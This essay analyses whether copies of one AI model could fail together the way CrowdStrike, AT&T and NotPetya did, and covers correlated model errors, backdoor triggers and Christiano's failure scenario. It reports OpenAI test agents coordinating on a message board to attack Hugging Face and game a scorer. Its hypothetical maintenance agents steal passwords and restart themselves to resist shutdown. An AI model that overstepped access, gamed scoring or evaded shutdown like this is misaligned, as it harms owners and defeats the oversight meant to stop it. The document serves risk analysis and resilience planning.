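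OpenAI noticed the agents' activity on 19 July, after a security alert, and began stopping the test runs. It connected the runs with the attack on Hugging Face the next day and later quarantined the research model's weights. It could have acted sooner, because in late May an internal team had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled the problems in early July did not know about it. Similarly, key staff at Bell Atlantic had not heard about the Los Angeles telephone outage of June 1991.

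About 500 of the 1,200 agents used the board without joining the attack. Almost every Windows computer that ran CrowdStrike's defective code and loaded the bad file crashed, but these agents behaved differently from one another, even though most were copies of the same model and they were in contact. Some of those that didn't join may have finished or run out of time before the attack began, or never read the messages about it. At least one appears to have refused because it judged the attack malicious. The reason matters for safety, because an agent that never saw the invitation might have accepted it.

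## The argument from software failures to AI fleets, premise by premise

The argument that a fleet of AI models could fail like the software in the earlier cases has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Copies of one model share its defects.
2. Some trigger will reach many of those copies together.
3. The loss will outrun human response.
4. No independent fallback will remain.
5. So one defect could cause a very large loss.

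All four premises have to be true of the same defect. The obsolete instructions that xAI accidentally restored in July 2025 affected its Grok bot everywhere on X, but xAI could turn the bot off, and probably few people depended on it for anything urgent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about AI catastrophes in general: evidence for one step doesn't support the whole sequence. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%. But they probably aren't independent, because a company that replaces its staff with agents loses both the people who might notice a failure and the people who could take over.

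### Copies of one model share its defects

This premise has the best support, because every copy of a model has the same weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that leading models still fail at some tasks that look simple, such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error during a long task. If a model has such a weakness, every copy of it does too, just as every CrowdStrike sensor from version 7.11 on lacked the 21st value.

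Copies of the same model can still give different answers. A model chooses its words partly at random, which engineers call sampling, so one copy may answer a question correctly while another gets it wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked each model every question five times to capture this variation. Copies also work with different contexts, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier messages each has received. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing agents as whole systems, including their memory and tools, and not by model alone. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 500 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents used the message board without joining in.

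Sampling doesn't protect a large fleet as much as this suggests. Suppose a request makes each copy fail with a probability of 30%. If 10,000 copies receive it, about 3,000 will fail. The number will rarely differ from that by more than 100, so the owner can't count on luck to make it much lower.

Sampling makes it useful to repeat a request when a defect causes failure less than half the time. If the owner runs the request 11 times and takes the majority answer, a 30% failure rate falls to about 8%. But a 70% failure rate rises to about 92%, because most runs give the wrong answer.

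So the copies share a tendency to fail, which can range from slight to nearly certain. This tendency was strong in the same-model pairs that *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested.

### A trigger that reaches many copies

For a hosted model, the equivalent of CrowdStrike's update file is a change to the weights or the standing instructions. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached users through such a change.

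A date is a less obvious trigger because a model has no clock of its own, but many agents receive the date in their instructions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert exploitable bugs into code under a chosen condition. The behaviour survived later safety training. If that condition were a date, every copy given the date would meet it on the same day. The experiment shows that such a trigger can exist, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model has one.

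A sceptic can reply that most copies of a model do unrelated work. A chatbot explaining chemistry to a student and an agent paying invoices don't read the same text, whereas file 291 went to every Windows sensor that was online. A defect in handling invoices would not affect the chemistry student. An outside input therefore threatens only the copies doing similar work with similar information, which may be far fewer than all the copies running.

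In some kinds of work, though, many agents do read the same things. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for a single stock, in which AI agents traded alongside random traders. The agents received a signal of the stock's true value. With ordinary market commentary, they kept the price closer to that value than the random traders did alone. The researchers then used the commentary to falsely tell every agent, in every round, that the signal was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

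The experiment demonstrates a shared trigger well, but it probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary false news story. The commentary told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they follow instructions. Each market used only one AI model, and each condition had only three runs. When the information was accurate, the agents' agreement made the market work better, which is a benefit of sameness that the software cases lack.

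### Losses that outrun human response

Knight Capital's trading software and CrowdStrike's update file both did great damage before anyone could stop them. The AI failures so far have mostly been slower. GPT-4o's flattery lasted days and Anthropic's three faults lasted weeks, which left plenty of time for people to step in.

Automatic protections can also stop some failures without human intervention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list several. These include fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, like the automatic trading limit that Knight Capital lacked.

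A slow failure can cost more than a fast one if nobody notices it. If 10,000 purchasing agents each place a $100 order every ten minutes, they spend $6 million an hour. If a defect makes every order wrong, someone will probably notice within five minutes, after $500,000 of bad orders. If the defect spoils only 1% of the orders and goes unnoticed for a week, the bad orders come to about $10 million. A limit on total spending would not catch this, because the total looks normal.

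Shared defects can make such a failure harder to notice. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, explains that when one agent checks another with the same weakness, the shared mistake looks like confirmation. A wrong payment then appears in the records as approved by two agents. The institute advises treating unanimous agreement about an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning.

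The premise is too narrow if it refers only to speed, because people can also fail to respond in time when they don't recognise a loss. This happened with the PathLAN program in British hospitals, which produced wrong but plausible results.

### Would another company's model fail differently?

With another developer's model as a backup, a business can keep operating if its main model's developer has an outage. It is less clear whether the backup will be right when the main model is wrong.

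Even models developed separately will make some mistakes together, because some tasks are hard for all of them. Ghanem uses an older model of software failures, by Eckhardt and Lee, to explain this. If the main model fails with probability p₁ and the backup with probability p₂, the chance that both fail on the same task is

p₁ × p₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the tasks that are harder for one model tend to be harder for the other. Suppose that one task in ten is hard, and that each model fails on 55% of the hard tasks and 5% of the easy ones. Each then fails on 10% of all tasks. If each model instead had the same 10% chance of failing on every task, both would fail on 1% of tasks. With the difference in difficulty, both fail on 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%, more than three times as many. The backup is still worth having, since it handles about two thirds of the tasks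 the main model fails on, but its failure rate on those tasks is much higher than its overall rate of 10%.

Real models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Gradient Institute reports a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports one comparison in which a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any direct connection between the models. A customer using one to check the other would have caught almost none of those errors.

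More accurate models shared a larger proportion of their errors. Some of this could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two models that both answer a question correctly will appear to share an error if the key is wrong. A larger proportion also doesn't necessarily mean more shared errors. If two weak models both get the same 30% of questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on half of those, they share a wrong answer on 15% of all questions. If two strong models both get the same 5% wrong and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, they share a wrong answer on only 4%.

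Part of the agreement comes from wrong answers that tempt everyone. Tieman and Markou corrected for this in a study of 38 models. On their scale, 0 means two models share errors only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always fail together with the same wrong answer. The average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. They judged similarity by how well a program could compress two models' writing together, which reveals shared patterns, rather than by which company made the models.

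If the relationship is causal, choosing very different models would therefore roughly halve the excess. It is also reassuring that both averages are much closer to chance than to complete agreement. But the correction attributes agreement to chance when all the models tend to give the same wrong answer, and that agreement would still harm a business looking for a backup.

Changing provider may not be enough to get a model that makes different errors. Ross and colleagues compared seven models' trading decisions and found no significant difference in how closely errors matched between pairs from the same provider and pairs from different providers. With only 21 pairs, they could have missed a moderate effect. Averaging the decisions of any number of these models would still have left about half the variance of a single model's errors. If the errors had been independent, the variance would have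 shrunk towards zero as more models were averaged.

The most detailed test, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), used programs written by AI agents. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-launch program separately, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The 2026 study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. It obtained 48 programs good enough to test and ran each on the same million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same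 inputs.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many found the circle passing through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, the second circle can be much larger than the first.

Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in groups of three, which reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. They consider this strong evidence for using several versions, but much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the single programs' failures. Without that program, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting helped less with the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

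In this experiment, none of the 11 tested programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed, so a customer could have avoided the mistake by choosing Codex. But it is hard to know beforehand which supplier's model lacks the defect that will matter.

A fallback does not have to be another AI model. The table, adapted from Ghanem's list of things that make systems fail in the same way, shows what several kinds of fallback could still share with the main model.

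| Fallback | What it could still share with the main model |
|---|---|
| Another copy | All the defects in the weights |
| Another developer's model | Public training data, and the instructions and tools that the business gives to both |
| Ordinary software with fixed rules | A mistake in the specification, the description of what the system should do |
| A person | The same mistaken specification, or the model's answer if the person sees it first |

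Ghanem argues that ordinary checking programs and mathematical proofs can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. For example, a program can reliably check that an invoice adds up but may have no rule for deciding whether the company ordered the goods. The premise that no fallback will remain is therefore often false for narrow tasks. It is most plausible where a business uses AI because the task has no fixed rules, and the business no longer has enough people who can do the task.

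### Can anyone repair the defects beforehand?

The year 2000 repairs depended on a known defect, a known date and a simple test. Developers have none of these for an undiscovered defect in an AI model. The model's weights are numbers, and a programmer can't search them for a mistake the way one could search old code for two-digit years.

Developers can test a model's behaviour, but these tests have become less dependable. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. If a Y2K program had worked whenever an engineer set the clock forward and failed only when the real date arrived, its good test results would not have protected its owner.

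*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, records of real use and deliberate attempts to make the agents fail, while exposing the agents to real consequences in stages. This should find common defects but can miss those with rare triggers, as staged rollouts of ordinary software have.

Once someone has found a defect, prevention becomes much easier. Anyone with access can try the same prompt on other models, and the developer of a hosted model can block it while working on a correction. The correction is less certain than a Y2K repair, because further training can change unrelated behaviour. The work also has no deadline, and most organisations left their Y2K repairs until the last few years even though they had one.

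### Remembered disasters and restored systems

The cases in this argument are a biased sample, because people remember CrowdStrike's worst update and not the thousands that worked. Narayanan and Kapoor point out a similar problem with the AI Incident Database, which takes its cases from news reports and so includes only what journalists found newsworthy. If one of the roughly 40,000 updates that CrowdStrike sends in ten years causes a disaster, we can learn a lot from it about how updates fail but very little about how often they fail.

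This objection is right that a list of disasters can't show that a fleet-wide AI failure is likely in any given year. But the argument is only that one defect could cause a very large loss, and a few well-documented cases can support a claim about what is possible. News reports also leave out failures that nobody notices or that a company keeps private, so the true number could be higher or lower than the record suggests.

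Another objection is that people eventually restored every one of these systems, including the 737 MAX. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a severe disaster from a permanent loss of the ability to recover, and the software cases are evidence only of the first. Some of the harm still could not be undone, including the deaths in the two 737 MAX crashes.

The repairs also depended on people and tools outside the failed fleet. Technicians could delete CrowdStrike's file by hand, but the ARPANET's engineers had to send their patch over the failing network, which badly delayed the patch. If a company's engineers needed an AI model to diagnose and repair a failure of that same model, the good record of past recoveries would be a poor guide to their chances of fixing it. A fleet should be much easier to restore if its failure leaves the engineers and their tools working.

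### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the argument. They grant that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause "catastrophically widespread data loss". They also apply the old warning about Windows to AI, saying that if many applications use the same model, an attacker can exploit its weaknesses in all of them. But they disagree that the right response is to predict the dangerous failures and restrict the technology beforehand. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the harm and keep essential functions going when something fails.

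The strongest version of this case treats the last two premises as descriptions of bad decisions that people can avoid. A company decides how much money an agent can spend, which files it can delete, whether someone can reverse its actions, and whether to keep another way of doing the work. These precautions are especially useful when nobody can list a model's defects, because they limit what a failing copy can do, whatever the cause. For example, an agent without permission to delete backups can't delete them, whether it has misread an instruction or followed a hostile one.

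They also expect organisations to be cautious. Organisations normally test a system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions, and one that behaves badly should fail that test. Companies that take too many risks can lose their business, as the robotaxi company Cruise did after losing its licence. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers could make a fleet-wide failure worse, in their view, because more applications would then depend on each model.

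A successful trial offers weaker protection than the argument's proponents suggest. It can reveal that a system is generally unreliable, but AT&T's update, CrowdStrike's code and MCAS all worked in ordinary service until specific conditions triggered their failures. Using models from more developers helps only to the extent that the models fail differently, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Limits on what each agent can do have neither weakness, so they are the stronger part of the case.

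*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor reason from history, arguing that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to relying on past adoption rates, but not to spending limits and backups, which would be useful even if adoption were very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that there is no useful class of similar past events from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. If so, neither the software failures nor the good record of recovery from them can establish whether the risk is high or low.

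The harder problem is getting governments and companies to pay for resilience. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Companies also have a reason to neglect it, because the spare staff and duplicate systems that would help in a fleet-wide failure look like waste while the model works.

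## Where an agent with a goal differs from a program that crashes

Limits on what each agent can do matter most when a failing agent keeps acting. CrowdStrike's sensor and AT&T's switches failed by stopping, but an agent can fail by continuing its task in a harmful way, which can be much harder to deal with.

### Ten thousand maintenance agents

Suppose a company supplies a maintenance agent to 10,000 businesses, one copy each. Every night the agent deletes unneeded files from the business's servers. All the copies run on the same hosted model and share a flaw in how they handle a backup with no date of last use. One evening the maker of a popular backup program releases an update that leaves this date blank, which triggers the flaw in all 10,000 copies that night.

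In the crashing fleet, the blank date makes every copy crash. In the deleting fleet, each copy takes the blank date to mean the backup is useless and deletes it. The copies in the resisting fleet also delete the backups, but they work around anyone who tries to stop them. If an administrator withdraws a copy's permission to delete files, the copy finds another administrator's password in an old script and uses that. If someone shuts the copy down, a scheduled task it set up earlier restarts it. The resisting agents have only learned in training to finish tasks by getting past obstacles, and none of the agents in these fleets seeks power.

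| | Crashing fleet | Deleting fleet | Resisting fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Within minutes, when the copies stop reporting | When a business looks for a missing backup | The same, or when an attempt to stop a copy fails |
| Stopping | Nothing to stop | One new instruction, or switching off the model | Switching off the model, then searching each business's systems |
| Repair | Restore the earlier version | Restore the earlier version, but the backups are gone | The same, and replace passwords and look for other changes |

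If each copy normally reports to the supplier every five minutes, the supplier of the crashing fleet sees almost at once that 10,000 copies have stopped reporting. The deleting fleet's reports look normal, or even better than normal because each copy has freed a lot of disk space. The first sign of trouble comes when a business needs a backup and can't find it. If one business in 1,000 needs a backup each day, that is 10 a day across the fleet, or one every 2.4 hours on average. If each business has 60 backups and its agent deletes one a minute, the agents finish within an hour, and there is about a 66% chance that nobody has looked for a backup by then.

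A fast response also matters more with an agent. Stopping the deleting fleet after ten minutes would save 50 of every 60 backups, while stopping a crashed copy would not reduce the loss.

A rollback fully repairs the crashing fleet, apart from one night's missed tidying, but in the deleting fleet it restores only the agent's old behaviour, not the files. Businesses can back up their current files the next day, so most will never need the deleted ones. But they can't recreate older versions, such as a database from before someone corrupted it.

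The resisting fleet takes the most work. The supplier can switch off the hosted model, but this doesn't remove the scheduled tasks and scripts that the copies left behind. If a specialist needs two hours to search each business's systems, searching them all takes 20,000 hours, or 25 working days for a hundred people. The example is plausible, since one of OpenAI's agents started a new message board in July 2026 after engineers had wiped the earlier one.

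A crash is usually easier to notice than an agent's wrong actions, and it leaves fewer changes to find and reverse. But it isn't always the milder failure. If the agents were running hospital equipment, stopping might do more harm than a few wrong actions.

### Making the damage reversible

The severity of a harmful act depends partly on where the agent works. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends managing the risk through an AI system's deployment context (its task and surroundings), affordances (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world) and permissions. It suggests first deciding whether the context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, and then assessing whether failures could cascade.

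In the backup example, the businesses could use storage that keeps deleted files for 30 days. About 300 of them would look for a backup in that time, so the supplier would almost certainly discover the flaw while every file was still recoverable, and the deleting fleet's failure would be only a nuisance. But a copy in the resisting fleet might use its borrowed password to empty the storage early, so the storage would have to block early deletion from every account, including the administrators'.

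### What a crashed program can't do

Unlike a crashed program, an agent can also read the context of a task, decline to do it, report a problem and take new instructions. A copy in the deleting fleet might find it odd that every backup on a server appears unused, and ask someone before deleting them.

Variation among copies of one model can help much more with detecting a failure than with reducing the size of the loss. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking. On average, that saves the backups of only about ten businesses out of 10,000. But the chance that at least one copy asks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, and its question might arrive in the first minute. A message that every backup has lost its date would also lead engineers to the cause quickly. This works only if someone reads the message, and Knight Capital's staff did not read theirs. It also fails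 if the flaw keeps every copy from seeing anything odd.

The supplier can tell the fleet that is deleting data, in ordinary English, to leave all backups alone, and the copies will obey at their next step even if no one has found the flaw yet. The agents could then list what they had deleted and restore whatever the storage still held. CrowdStrike could not send instructions to computers that crashed before they could connect to the network.

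An agent that takes instructions may also take them from the wrong source, such as the agent that posted a go-ahead during the attack on Hugging Face. The copies in the resisting fleet treat an order to stop as an obstacle to their goal, so they have lost the most valuable of these abilities.

### MCAS and its pilots

Software can work against people without being an agent in this sense. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down again after the pilots had brought it up, but it had no model of the pilots or their intentions.

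The pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor, but an AI copy from the resisting fleet would have looked for another way to move the stabiliser. This difference matters most when people have time to try several ways to stop a system. The pilots of the two aircraft that crashed had only minutes, and MCAS defeated their efforts just by repeating the same command.

### NotPetya, 2017

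NotPetya, malware released in June 2017, also did great harm without any understanding of its victims, but its makers had designed it to cause harm. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* blamed the Russian military, which it said was trying to destabilise Ukraine, and called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Russia denied responsibility.

The attack began with a Ukrainian company whose accounting program, M.E.Doc, was common among firms doing business in Ukraine. According to New Jersey Courts' *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace*, a summary of a later insurance case, someone gained access to the company's systems, and the malware then arrived through its program. It spread to at least 64 countries, moving between Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything (Elgan, 2024). It used EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows that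 had leaked from the US National Security Agency, and Mimikatz, which collected users' passwords.

At the drug company Merck, NotPetya infected 10,000 computers in 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for 'Hostile/Warlike Action'* (2023). It eventually reached more than 40,000. NotPetya entered the shipping company Maersk through an office in Odessa. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms* quotes Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security, as saying that most of the damage happened within seven minutes. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in Copenhagen still worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (2025).

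NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to a record at Policy Commons, a catalogue of policy publications. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, as SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* reports. Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), which also cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That 80% probably doesn't refer to money, because if the $10 billion figure is right, it would leave only $2 billion for all other countries, and Merck's claim and Maersk's loss alone total $1.7 billion.

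Merck's claim comes to about $35,000 per infected computer, while a rough minimum for CrowdStrike's outage is $635 per computer. The figures cover different kinds of loss, but a large gap makes sense because CrowdStrike's customers could restore a computer, with its data intact, by deleting one file.

NotPetya's victims had no such remedy. The malware overwrote the part of the disk that a computer reads first at startup, so infected machines could not start. It displayed a ransom note, but Elgan says the attackers had no means of restoring the data. Microsoft broke the encryption for Maersk, but only one device at a time, which was too slow to be practical.

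The backups were on the same network, and Maersk lost both the main and the backup copies of Active Directory, the Windows system that records a company's users and computers and what each may access. One copy survived because a power cut had taken an office in West Africa offline. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* places the office in Lagos, though other accounts place it in Ghana. Maersk had the server flown out with an employee. According to its chairman, quoted in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, the company then reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days.

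Limiting permissions would probably have helped a great deal. Maersk later gave employees administrator rights only for short periods, on request. Banks, its former technology chief, told Computer Weekly that if this rule had been in place in 2017, he would have expected 400 to 500 infected machines instead of 55,000. His guess fits how the malware used stolen passwords.

NotPetya shows that identical software can do lasting damage faster than people can respond, even if none of the copies can reason. It is little evidence of how often a flawed agent would do something similar, because NotPetya's makers intended the destruction. A maintenance agent would not have to steal access as NotPetya did, because its owners would already have given it access to their files. But the agent might notice that it was damaging a shipping company and stop, which NotPetya could not do.

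### Christiano's "correlated automation failure"

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a much worse kind of fleet-wide failure in *What failure looks like*. He predicted that society may reach a point "where we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". He was writing about AI systems that try to gain influence and would take advantage of society's inability to recover, though the phrase alone could also describe a very large CrowdStrike outage.

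His argument starts with training, which searches through many possible ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because doing good work is a way to gain influence. Developers would therefore have trouble telling such a system from a helpful one. Meanwhile, companies, governments and armies would come to depend on AI. They would fix small failures as they appeared, so there might be no medium-sized failure to warn them.

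Once people could no longer recover from a joint failure, the systems would have more to gain from controlling the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well. Christiano thought such a failure would most likely happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, making the crisis worse and pushing others into conditions unlike those of their training, where they would fail too. *What failure looks like* distinguishes this from an ordinary accident because it leaves behind powerful systems that still seek influence and that people probably can't remove.

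Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems, though he found it very plausible that it would by default. In 2021 he told Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, that many AIs with hidden goals defecting together was far more speculative than AIs tampering with the data used to score them. He also expected that some misaligned systems might fail in mundane ways, such as cheating to get a good performance review, which would give researchers something to study. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to trick a scorer fit this description fairly well.

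### Every world leader launching a coup

One reader replied to Christiano's post that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. The reader compared the danger to every world leader launching a coup at the same time. Today's world might not recover from that, but this doesn't make it likely, because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate and hold one another to a plan.

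Another reader answered that such failures can happen without much coordination, as when many of China's military commanders became warlords around the same time in the early twentieth century. This reader thought world leaders don't attempt coups today mostly because they wouldn't gain anything from them. The first reader thought coordination would be difficult for AI systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. A summary of the discussion, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, credits this exchange to Richard Ngo and Wei Dai.

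A later commenter objects that the scenario is too vague to test. The scenario doesn't specify whether the AI systems would need control of armies or basic infrastructure to make recovery impossible, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. This is a serious weakness, because without those details nobody can tell how close society is to the point Christiano describes.

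### Without systems that seek influence

The coup analogy shows that a joint failure can be possible without being likely. But its point about coordination applies less well to copies that share a defect. AT&T's switches failed together without any plan or incentive to do so. The likelihood of such a failure depends on the chance that a trigger reaches many copies.

Ordinary flaws also aren't timed to do the most harm. If a fleet-wide failure happened at a random time once in ten years, and society were unable to recover from one during one week of each year, the two would coincide about once in 520 years. Systems looking for an opportunity could wait for the next such week. The risk from ordinary flaws is probably higher than this calculation suggests, because a crisis can itself trigger the failure, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars. This part of Christiano's argument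 doesn't require any system to want influence.

Christiano's point about dependence also holds. He told Filan that people who have delegated their work to AI may have nobody else to give it to. If the same model does the work, checks it and helps repair it, one flaw could disable all three. Dung and Mai similarly argue that using several techniques to keep AI systems safe helps only to the extent that the techniques don't fail together. Christiano thought that staying able to recover would take a large and possibly very expensive effort to rely less on fragile machines.

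People would probably not lose control permanently after a failure like the deleting fleet's. The agents would still obey an order to stop, and people could rebuild from whatever records and skills they had left. Rebuilding might take years if they had lost a great deal, but no system would be working against them.

The resisting fleet is a harder case. Its copies don't want influence, but their maintenance job never ends because the servers fill up again every night, so they could keep getting around their owners for as long as they ran. They would have no reason to hide between jobs or prepare for a better opportunity unless the task required it, which would give engineers a much better chance of finding and removing them all.
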